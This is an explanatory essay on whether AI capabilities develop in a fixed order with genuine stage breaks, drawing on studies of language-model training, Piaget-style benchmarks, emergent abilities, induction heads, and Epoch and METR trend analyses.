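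The success on relative clauses was also misleading. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by matching the verb to the nearest noun, "lady", without identifying the subject. This shortcut fails when the two nouns differ in number. On relative-clause sentences where the nouns differed in this way, the 48 models never scored above chance, although a larger GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text scored above 75%. So the small models had not learned the third stage's grammar when they appeared to reach that stage.

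The rule for deciding when a skill was acquired also caused problems. Under the 90% rule, subject-verb agreement in a simple sentence was among the last skills that the models acquired, and a long-distance question was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that a model with a low final score can reach 90% of that score early because of noise. For the comparison with children, they instead counted a probe as learned at 55% accuracy, and agreement in simple sentences came first.

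### Whether the result has held up

Later studies also support the finding that the order is repeatable, including one that used much less similar models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Some of the models were trained on very different texts. A task counted as acquired when accuracy first passed 80%. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation between the orders in which the two models acquired the tasks averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Copying text and working out simple references came early, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, forming plurals and "-ing" forms, translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks.

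This agreement depends on using a fixed cutoff. When Liu and colleagues instead dated each task to the point where a model reached a fraction of its own best score, as Evanson's team had done, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and one pair of models had a correlation of 0.08. The fixed cutoff seems better suited to comparing strong models with weak ones, because under a relative cutoff a skill counts as learned even if its score stalls at a low level.

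The correlation of 0.81 may also be somewhat inflated, for the same reason as Guttman's coefficient. The researchers put every task that a model never acquired into a single group at the end of its order. A task that is too hard for nearly all the models therefore adds to the agreement but provides little evidence about sequence. For example, scores on several tasks that involved spelling words backwards stayed near zero throughout training. A stricter check would use only the tasks that both models in a pair had acquired.

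The finding of parallel learning is more doubtful. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied the small GPT-2 at about 450 checkpoints and confirmed the results in three training runs. They measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed between two contexts that should lead to different words, rather than scoring answers as right or wrong. For example, we expect a recipient after "gave away free burritos to the" and a place after "goes to the". If the model makes the same predictions in both contexts, it has not begun to distinguish the two kinds of verb.

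By this measure, the skills started at clearly different times and in the same order in all three runs. Within the first 100 steps, the model began to distinguish verbs that take an object from verbs that don't. It began to distinguish verbs of giving from verbs of motion after step 100, and most of its learning of relative clauses began around step 1,000 or later. Before each skill started, the difference in predictions stayed near zero.

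Jian and Manning describe this as sequential learning and contrast it with the 2023 result. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. A model can become more accurate on subject-verb agreement by learning to match the verb to the nearest noun, so the 48 models may have shown early improvements before they learned any of the grammar being tested.

But the new result doesn't show that a model has to master one skill before the next can start. Relative clauses with verbs of giving began to affect predictions at a median of 1,900 steps. The model's separation of giving verbs from motion verbs peaked only at step 3,000, so the later skill started while the earlier one was still developing. The staggered starts are compatible with the later skill needing a little of the earlier one, or with no dependence between them.

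School mathematics provides another familiar order to test. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) tested checkpoints of Pythia 12B, an openly available language model, against a school curriculum. After 28,000 steps, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By 57,000 steps, it did equally well on two first-grade skills, and about halfway through training it started becoming proficient at evaluating simple squares and cubes, a sixth-grade skill. These results come from one model, which reached 30% accuracy on only seven of the curriculum's skills. A sixth-grade skill may also be easy for a language model if its answers are short and common in the training text.

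Even if capabilities arrive in a stable order, a forecaster who knows that order could be badly wrong about when the next one will arrive. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the point at which a capability appears depends heavily on a model's random start, and that larger models acquire capabilities earlier and more often.

### Piaget's order applied to models

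Other researchers have used the order proposed by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose four stages of childhood run from an infant's understanding of objects to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. If AI systems followed this order, they would not pass tests for a later stage while failing tests for an earlier one.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CogLM*, wrote 1,220 text-based multiple-choice questions covering ten abilities Piaget described. To check the questions, they gave them to people aged 6 to 20. Across 141 usable questionnaires, score correlated with age at about 0.72. They then tested several families of language models, adjusting the scores so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100. The averages below come from the published scores for each ability.

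| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 30 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 74 | 72 | 59 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 95 | 88 | 64 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 93 | 83 | 73 |
| Adults | 99 | 90 | 94 | 93 |

Scores on separate abilities support Piaget's order less well than the stage averages do. Every model's average falls from stage to stage, which looks like strong support, but GPT-4 scored 99.4 on deduction, a stage-4 ability, and only 78.7 on two stage-3 abilities, induction and the reversal of operations. OPT 6.7B, a much weaker model, scored −4 on understanding that hidden objects persist, a stage-1 ability, and 41 on the use of symbols, a stage-2 ability.

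We can apply Loevinger's test to these results by setting a pass mark of 80 and counting only violations between stages. There are two violations, because GPT-4 passes deduction but fails induction and reversal. We would expect 9.25 if the abilities were independent, so H is 0.78, which is a strong scale by Mokken's rule. With pass marks of 60, 70 or 90, H ranges from 0.73 to 0.92. But the four models range from very weak to fairly strong, so we would expect a high H even if Piaget's later tests were simply harder and his stages had no role in how the models developed.

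Wang and colleagues also convert the scores into ages, using a weighted sum of the four stage averages, and put GPT-4 at 20 years. Successes at stage 4 can therefore make up for failures at stage 1, which the stage model rules out. The age summarizes the total score and is not evidence that a model passed through the earlier stages.

The results look quite different when the questions involve pictures and videos. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built CoreCognition, a benchmark of 1,503 questions on 12 abilities from three of Piaget's stages. They left out the preoperational stage, which they treated as a transition without distinct abilities. They tested 230 models with 11 prompts each, and rotated the answer options so that a model couldn't gain by favouring one position.

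Overall, the models did better on later-stage abilities than on earlier ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy for a few of them.

| | Object permanence (early) | Perspective taking (middle) | Understanding intentions (late) | Tool use (late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 92 | 82 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 43 | 85 | 97 |
| o1 | 57 | 55 | 88 | 98 |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 53 | 83 | 31 | 95 |

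With a pass mark of 80%, GPT-4o and o1 pass the tests of both late abilities but fail those of object permanence and perspective taking, which clearly violates the order. QVQ-72B-Preview, an open model, passes perspective taking and does very badly on intentions, so Piaget's order isn't simply reversed either. These models are now old, and newer ones may have closed many of the gaps. The violations would still count, because a single system that acquires a late ability without the early ones disproves the claim that every system must acquire the early ones first.

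Increasing model size didn't produce the expected order. Li and colleagues found that scores on seven of the nine early- and middle-stage abilities rose significantly less with size than scores on late-stage abilities. Larger models even did worse at perspective taking. The researchers also found only weak correlations between some early abilities and most later ones, and concluded that early abilities don't serve as scaffolding for later ones the way they do in people.

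Correlations between abilities are weaker evidence about a fixed order than violations, which are systems that have the later ability without the earlier one. If the later ability requires the earlier one, no system should have only the later one, but many may have only the earlier one. Systems with only the earlier ability lower the correlation without contradicting the claimed order.

A defender of Piaget's order could question the tests. GPT-4 scored 96 on text questions such as whether a ball under a cloth is still on the table. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, got only 49% on object permanence in CoreCognition, where the questions included videos of a ball hidden under moving cups. The models may know that hidden objects persist but fail the test because they have trouble following the video. The studies disagree about the order partly because they measure different things under similar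 names.

A model may pass a late-stage test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) argues that models' complex skills fail when the details of a task change because those skills are not built on simpler ones. On this view, a model that passes a late-stage test without the early abilities hasn't reached the late stage. The argument is useful only if we can identify such fragile skills without assuming the order we are testing.

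One such check is to change the details of the questions. Li and colleagues made versions of 45 CoreCognition questions that kept the wording but reversed the correct answer. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they had learned typical answers to familiar scenes. Anyone defending Piaget's order would need to show that models rely on such answers more often for late-stage questions than for early ones.

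### Difficulty, frequency and dependence

Suppose that models do reliably acquire skill A before skill B. At least three explanations are possible, and more than one may apply:

- *Difficulty*: B takes more training or a larger model than A, even when the training text contains equal numbers of examples of both.
- *Frequency*: the training text contains more examples of A.
- *Dependence*: B uses A, so a model that lacks A can't learn B, or needs more examples to learn it.

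Only dependence gives us reason to expect that the next developer's system will also need A before B. A developer could reverse the other two kinds of order by changing the training text or putting enough effort into B.

Frequency is a serious rival explanation in the language studies. Evanson and colleagues point out that simple sentences are more common as well as less complex than nested ones, so their results can't separate the effects of frequency and complexity. Jian and Manning say that differences in frequency could also have produced their sequence. Comparisons with children have the same problem. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn words helps predict when children learn them. The models' order did not improve the predictions once the researchers had accounted for each word's frequency, concreteness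 and word class. In a separate analysis of 20 children, models trained on a child's own language environment did slightly better than chance at identifying the words the child could say. Word frequency alone did better, and the models' advantage disappeared after the researchers controlled for it.

Even when one task contains another, it is hard to rule out that a model learns the larger task later only because it is more difficult. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* includes composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which combines forming the "-ing" word with changing to capitals. If a model does each part correctly 88% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both right only about 77% of the time. With a cutoff of 80%, the model would count as having acquired both parts but not the composite, even though learning the parts may not have helped it learn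 the composite.

It is therefore surprising that 22 of the 76 composites appeared before at least one of their parts. Of these, 19 appeared before one part and 3 appeared before both. Those 3 all involved finding a first letter. The composites may have been an easier test of that skill than the task meant to isolate it, because they use single words, while Liu and colleagues' example of the separate task uses a whole sentence.

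Human development provides some evidence about dependence, but only indirectly. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 14 domains of ability into three layers, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom, language and reasoning in the middle, and planning and moral reasoning at the top. It places each domain by whether it develops early in people and whether other abilities use it. When these criteria conflict, it gives the second more weight.

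That is a sensible priority, because an early ability may have no role in a later one. But evidence about what people's abilities rely on may not carry over to models either. Fang and colleagues say their method does not validate the dependencies they propose. They also describe what they call "ability inversion", in which a model does well on advanced tasks but remains unreliable on basic ones. Their layers are better read as dependencies to test than as an order in which models will develop.

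### Why dependence takes an experiment

The three explanations make different predictions only when researchers change the training, so watching more training runs without intervening can't show which one is right.

| Explanation | More examples of B | Training on A withheld | Extra training on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | B arrives sooner, at a higher cost than A | No effect on B | No effect on B |
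| Frequency | The order may reverse | No effect on B | No effect on B |
| Dependence | B still has to wait for A, or costs more without it | B arrives late or never | B needs fewer examples |

If researchers only add examples of A, the comparison is unfair because the model gets more training overall, which might help it with everything. They should replace unrelated text with the examples of A, keep the number of examples of B constant, and measure a third skill that should not depend on A. If that skill improves as much as B, the extra training on A has helped generally, and they have found no special link between A and B.

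Withholding A is hard because a model may learn it from indirect evidence. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) describes filtered-corpus training, in which researchers remove every example of a construction from the training text and test whether the model learns it anyway. Models have done so for several constructions, including rare phrases such as "a beautiful five days". A model that acquires B without any direct examples of A may therefore still have acquired A, so experimenters need to remove A from the text and also test for it after training.

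These experiments also show how one skill could support another without clearly coming first. A model can apparently piece together a rare construction from related, more common ones, so that ability may depend on several partial skills. This would fit the staggered, overlapping starts in GPT-2 better than a rule that each skill must be complete before the next begins.

Researchers have tested dependence directly in some cases. Liu and colleagues describe Skill-It, a 2023 framework by Mayee Chen and others. It draws an arrow from A to B if training on A reduces the amount of data needed to learn B. This is a weak form of dependence, since a model may be able to learn B without A if it has more data. It is still the right kind of evidence, because it comes from changing what the model learns. However, Skill-It mostly concerns training after a model's initial training on general text, and it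 defines skills as clusters of data, so its arrows may not connect the capabilities in a stage model.

Researchers can also intervene on the model itself. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* tracked attention patterns, which determine the earlier words that a model draws on as it processes a text. Transferring patterns that a model had learned later in training into one of its earlier checkpoints could make a capability appear sooner. In those cases, the result is causal evidence that the missing pattern had been holding the capability back. Because the pattern is an internal mechanism rather than a capability, researchers would have to show that it also produces an earlier capability to support a stage model.

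No experiment of this kind has yet tested the wider claim that later abilities need core knowledge. Luo and colleagues proposed generating large amounts of synthetic training data about basics such as objects and space, but did not train a model on it. Training some models on this data and others on the same amount of unrelated data would show whether a better grasp of objects makes a model's mechanical reasoning more reliable.

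Researchers could run a similar test of OpenAI's claim that reasoning enables agency. They could take several copies of one model, train half on reasoning problems, give the other half an equal amount of unrelated training, and then train all of them on the same agent tasks. They would have to check that the second group remained poor reasoners, since practice as an agent might teach reasoning. If the poor reasoners became good agents just as quickly, agency would not depend on reasoning for those tasks, even if every AI company had released a reasoning model before an agent.

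## How to test for breaks between stages

Growth can follow a fixed order and still be smooth. Every child reaches a height of 100 centimetres before 110, but 110 centimetres is a cut point rather than the start of a new stage, and we could move it to 109 or 112 without misdescribing how children grow. Besides a fixed order, a stage model needs a *break*, a place where development itself changes. Researchers should be able to find a break even if they don't know where the model puts it.

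### Signs of a real transition

Psychologists who studied Piaget's stages needed a way to tell a break between stages from a period of fast growth. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, borrowed a method from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that change suddenly when their causes change gradually. For example, a stove heats water steadily, and at a certain temperature the liquid turns to gas.

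They define a sudden jump as a large change in behaviour that results from a small change in whatever controls it. The change in the cause must be small because a large one could explain the jump by itself. If a child's scores jump after a move to a new school, for example, the new school may be the reason, so the jump is not evidence that the child's thinking has reorganized itself.

Their main model, the *cusp*, has one behaviour, Z, and two controls, X and Y. The behaviour settles where

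Z³ − YZ − X = 0

If Y is −3, the equation has one solution for every X, so Z rises smoothly as X rises. If Y is 3, it has three solutions whenever X lies between −2 and 2, and the middle one is unstable. Suppose the system stays in its current state until that state disappears. As X rises, Z rises gradually to −1, then jumps to 2 when X reaches 2. If X then falls, Z falls gradually to 1, then drops to −2 when X reaches −2. The same gradual change in X therefore produces either smooth growth or a jump, depending on Y.

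Van der Maas and Molenaar list eight signs of such a transition, taken from Gilmore's work. The right-hand column below shows the signs adapted to AI training.

| Sign | What it would look like in AI models |
|---|---|
| Two clusters | Scores pile up at a low and a high value |
| Inaccessible middle | Hardly any model stays at a score in between |
| Sudden jump | A little more training or size produces a large gain |
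| Divergence | Nearly identical training runs end in different clusters |
| Hysteresis | The ability appears at one amount of relevant training data and disappears only at a much lower amount |
| Strong response to disturbance | A small dose of extra training has unusually large effects |
| Slow recovery | A disturbed model takes longer to settle |
| Unusual variance | Answers fluctuate more than before or after |

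The first five belong to the transition itself, although some systems may not show hysteresis. The last three can appear shortly before it, so they might serve as warnings.

Van der Maas and Molenaar's best example of clustering is Bentler's 1970 study of 560 children aged 4 to 8. It tested *conservation*, the understanding that a lump of clay weighs the same after someone rolls it into a sausage. The scores formed two clusters. Bentler had expected a third, of children partway to understanding, and took its absence as evidence against Piaget's stages. Van der Maas and Molenaar drew the opposite conclusion, because a child in the middle of a real transition should answer like the children in one cluster or the other.

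Clusters alone don't prove that there is a break. If children pass through the middle scores quickly but continuously, a test on any one day will find few of them there, so their scores can still form two clusters. Van der Maas and Molenaar therefore want to see several signs together, because they would not expect fast, continuous growth to produce the others.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

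AI researchers at first debated breaks mostly in terms of model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On their graphs, scores stayed near the level of guessing across a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right. On one test of word meaning, scores rose above chance only when Google's PaLM reached 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called this kind of change a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as boiling.

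Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rules had produced most of these jumps. Suppose a task has L steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If errors are independent, it completes the task with probability p to the power L. With 50 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 50 right |
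|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 95% |

Between the first row and the third, accuracy per step improves by a tenth, while success on the whole task increases more than a hundredfold. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing every question on a 100-question test and so appearing to lack the ability completely.

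Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One gives credit only for matching the target text exactly, and the other only for ranking the correct option highest.

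Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that models' predictions were already improving at sizes where scores were flat. But they doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where answers have no steps to get partly right.

Later critics questioned whether the smooth measures captured the ability at all. *Schaeffer's* alternative for multiple-choice questions was the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers (lower is better). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve while a model learns nothing about the questions. With four options and correct answers spread evenly among them, a model that is always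 certain of option A averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% averages 0.75, half as much, although it knows no more about which answers are correct.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the same paper's conclusion that abilities appear when a model's *pre-training loss*, its error in predicting text, falls to a tipping point, and that this point remains under continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, still changes abruptly under other scoring rules.

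An agent has to get many steps right in a row, so a model could go from useless to useful as an agent within a year while its reliability on each step rose smoothly. Employers would notice this sudden change and have good reason to care about it, but it wouldn't show that agents are a new stage. To show that, we would need to find a break in the skills that make up the task.

### What hundreds of training runs reveal

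Studies of model size usually train one model at each size, so they can't show whether a jump would happen at the same size again. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from 200 random starts at each size. They trained the models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones.

At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, with some models able to handle the longer numbers and others of the same design mostly unable to. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped as soon as successes outnumbered failures.

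Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size might see a jump between any two rows, or none at all. Zhao and colleagues found that performance rose smoothly with size for some random starts and jumped for others.

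This result challenges both sides of the dispute. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them. The two clusters first appeared, quite abruptly, when models reached three layers or two *attention heads* per layer (the components that choose which earlier text to use), but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. The size at which a jump appeared was therefore not a fixed threshold for learning the skill, and the smallest size at which a model *can* learn a skill may be well below the size at which it usually does.

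Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an existing language model. They reset its final layers in 80 random ways and continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. With 5% exam questions in the mix, nearly all the models scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

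These experiments show three of van der Maas and Molenaar's signs together: clusters, a sparsely occupied middle, and similar learners that end up far apart. They are good evidence of real breaks, but the skills are very narrow. The low-scoring Qwen models had failed to learn the format of a multiple-choice answer, which is too narrow a skill to count as a stage.

### Abrupt changes inside models

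A break in behaviour would be more convincing if something inside the model changed at the same time. The best-known example is *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. When a text repeats the first part of an unusual name, an induction head helps the model predict the rest from the earlier occurrence.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (word fragments). Induction heads formed, and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Before the change, the earlier text typically made a model assign the correct next token less than 1.2 times as much probability, a gain of under 0.15 *nats* (a unit of prediction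 error). Afterward, it was about 1.5 times as much, or 0.4 nats.

More recent studies have found other abrupt changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked word length, vocabulary and the statistics of correct words in a small model's output. In all five training runs, these measures changed together around steps 230 to 250. The variety of incorrect words also peaked then, and the model briefly made more errors. This resembles the instability that van der Maas and Molenaar expected near a transition. The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than agreement between separate tests would be, because they all describe the same generated text.

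Models don't all change in the same way. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared accuracy on grammar tests with changes in the models' internal activity. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and internal activity changed substantially over the same period. OLMo-1B went through smaller changes at 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. Its internal activity kept changing until 3 trillion tokens, although its accuracy had mostly levelled off.

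Whether Pythia's change was sudden depends on how we measure the length of training. The rise took place within the first 1.4% of the 286 billion tokens that the study followed, so it looks abrupt on an ordinary graph. But the number of tokens grew thirtyfold during the rise, so it looks gradual on a logarithmic graph, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, points out that a capability may appear suddenly while its internal mechanism develops gradually. Researchers therefore can't infer an internal break from a jump in scores, and have to measure both the scores and the mechanism.

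Researchers can look for breaks between stages using a property of training that doesn't depend on a capability test. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks *degeneracy*, roughly how much a model's parameters can change without affecting its prediction error. It compares changes in degeneracy with changes in the model's structure and behaviour, and reports preliminary evidence of a link. If the link holds in larger models, researchers could use degeneracy to propose stage boundaries, then test whether capabilities change there.

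All these changes happen within a single training run, many of them early on, and involve skills such as grammar or copying a pattern. A stage model like the one OpenAI proposed describes much broader changes, between systems that companies trained months or years apart. The available evidence about those broader changes consists mostly of trends in scores.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

The research organization Epoch AI has made the most systematic attempt to find a change in those trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures:

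- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many benchmarks
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts as an equal step
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, in which models have five attempts to submit working code, with no external tools

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, representing a constant pace. Another could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. A third used separate lines for *reasoning models*, which produce intermediate reasoning before they answer, and for all other models. The remaining five curved smoothly upwards, ranging from one that rose barely faster than a straight line to a "hyperbolic" curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

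The choice of models can also affect the result, so Epoch selected the data in four ways. The first used only models that set a record on release, and the second used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth changed that daily series by drawing a line from each record to the next, so that a developer doesn't appear to progress faster just because it releases more often.

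A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on the next six months of data, added one more observation and repeated the process.

On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 has been faster than a single straight line would suggest. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted these measures best. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

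The test provides good evidence that progress sped up on those three measures, but much weaker evidence of a break. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so progress may have accelerated without a jump. Epoch also decided in advance which models counted as reasoning models, so the boundary in the two-line curve wasn't derived from the scores. The cause is uncertain too, because developers began using more computing power for answers and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) over the same few months.

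The newest scores continue the faster trend. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 on the ECI and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167, a gain of about 16 points a year. In September 2026, it estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The ECI has therefore risen in a nearly straight line since the change in 2024. Companies released many agents during this period, but the index has no obvious second bend where OpenAI's scheme would place a new level.

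METR's time horizons also began growing faster. In January 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days for the full series since 2019. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit, so we can't tell from this series whether the pace changed again in 2026.

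### Why a change of speed is not a change of kind

AI progress could speed up without producing a new kind of capability if developers spent more money, used more computing power or trained more heavily for the tasks in popular benchmarks. Similarly, a factory that adds a night shift may double its output without making anything new. A new kind of capability could also appear without a speedup. If a factory switched from bicycles to motorcycles and kept producing 100 vehicles a day, a graph of its daily output would show no change.

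An advocate of stages could reply that reasoning models work differently from earlier ones. They generate intermediate steps and can use more computing power on a hard question. That is a difference in method, and the graph of scores adds little evidence for it. To show that it is also a difference between stages, the advocate would need to show that reasoning models have a distinct set of capabilities that occur together and that models without the new training lack.

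The cause of the change also matters. The 2024 jump came from developers deliberately introducing new training methods. By van der Maas and Molenaar's standard, it would count as a real transition only if a gradual increase in reasoning training produced a sudden change in what models could do, as gradual heating makes water boil. Epoch's test doesn't check this, because it uses released models rather than models given controlled, gradually increasing amounts of reasoning training.

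### How a measuring scale can create or remove a break

A break on a graph can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Stretching the scale unevenly keeps the models in the same order, as long as higher scores remain higher, but it can change the relative distances between them. This can put a bend in a straight line or make a large gain look ordinary.

The next table uses six invented models, released at regular intervals. The last column gives the number of tasks longer than an hour that each model solves on a test. The test has 10 tasks for each doubling of task length between 1 and 4 hours, and 5 for each doubling beyond that. We assume that a model solves every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it.

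| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since the first model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 hours | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 hours | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 64 hours | 6 | 40 |
| 6 | 256 hours | 8 | 50 |

Progress accelerates sharply when measured in hours. When measured in doublings, it is steady up to model 3 and then continues at twice the rate. The number of tasks solved rises at a constant rate throughout. All three columns are correct and put the models in the same order. The apparent break in the doublings column does not show up in the tasks column because of the mix of tasks on the test.

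The ECI depends on choices like these. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. The equal steps come from a statistical model in which a benchmark score depends on the gap between an AI model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. On a typical S-shaped curve, an AI model scores 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. The index therefore treats a rise from 73% to 88% as equal to a rise from 88% to 95%. This convention is reasonable, but the scores alone don't establish that the two gains in ability are equal.

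The choice of benchmarks may matter more. If newer benchmarks concentrate on tasks that suit reasoning models, or separate strong models more finely than the old ones did, an index could bend upwards when the new benchmarks are added. The statistical model corrects for differences in difficulty and steepness, but only if its curve fits old and new benchmarks equally well.

A steady trend on one scale can have a different shape on another. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI was an exponential curve in hours. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. METR's doubling time of 89 days is about 2.9 months, so either the conversion has changed or the two measures differ on the recent pace.

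The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration are also not independent of one another. They all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. The ECI and the mathematics index also use similar statistical models, and both include mathematics benchmarks. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML could therefore mean that the break isn't general. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to detect a change.

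### Evidence that does not depend on the scale

Stretching the total score does not affect evidence about which tasks models can do, as opposed to how many. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 tasks, but the newer one passes 25 that the older one fails and fails 25 that the older one passes. If models on the same side of a proposed boundary had similar patterns of success, while models on opposite sides differed like this even when their totals matched, that would be evidence of a change in kind. Researchers would need to check that the pattern held for tasks that developers had not specifically trained for.

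A gap between clusters can also be informative when we know that models can score inside it. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. On test sentences where only the grammatical rule worked, models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently used the shortcut. The three-layer results show that scores between these two groups are possible, and they would still lie between the groups however we stretched the scale.

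The most direct test would vary the suspected cause in small steps. Researchers could give each group of copies of a model slightly more reasoning training than the last, then test them all on the same tasks with the same harness. If reasoning is a stage, the copies should split into low and high scorers at some amount of training, with few in between and unstable performance near the split. Researchers could then gradually replace the reasoning problems with other text to see whether the ability disappeared at the same point or persisted well below it. Steady improvement across the copies as training increased would suggest that "reasoner" is a label for the upper part of a continuous range.

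Repeating this experiment hundreds of times with the largest models would cost too much, as Zhao and colleagues note. Researchers will have to use smaller models, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones. A developer could still save checkpoints during the reasoning training of one large model and publish the results for each task. Outsiders could then see whether scores on groups of related tasks changed together over a short stretch of training or each improved at its own pace.

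## What to do when a system shows several stages at once

A system may pass some tests of a stage and fail others. We then need either a rule for combining the results into one stage or a reason not to assign a single stage. Psychologists faced this problem earlier, when they tried to assign children to stages of development.

### Uneven development in children

A seven-year-old usually understands that a ball of clay rolled into a sausage still contains the same amount of clay. Most children don't accept that it weighs the same until they are nine or ten, or that it has the same volume until eleven or twelve. The logic is identical each time, since nobody has added or removed any clay. Piaget used the term *horizontal décalage* (French for a lag) for success on one task and failure on another of the same logical form.

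All three insights belong to the same stage in Piaget's scheme, yet children acquire them over about five years. We could assign a stage separately for each subject, so that an eight-year-old has reached the stage for amounts but not for weights. Or we could say that a child can be in a stage without having all of its abilities. This second option makes the theory harder to test, because a missing ability would no longer count as evidence against the stage.

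Part of the lag may come from the format of the tasks. In one experiment, 37 children aged five to ten put seven sticks in order of length and seven identical-looking cubes in order of weight. Ordering by weight was much harder. But when the children could see only two sticks at a time, ordering by length became much harder too. The difficulty may therefore lie partly in combining separate comparisons, which weighing objects by hand also requires. If an AI system fails a task in one format, evaluators should likewise try the same task in another format before concluding that the system lacks the ability.

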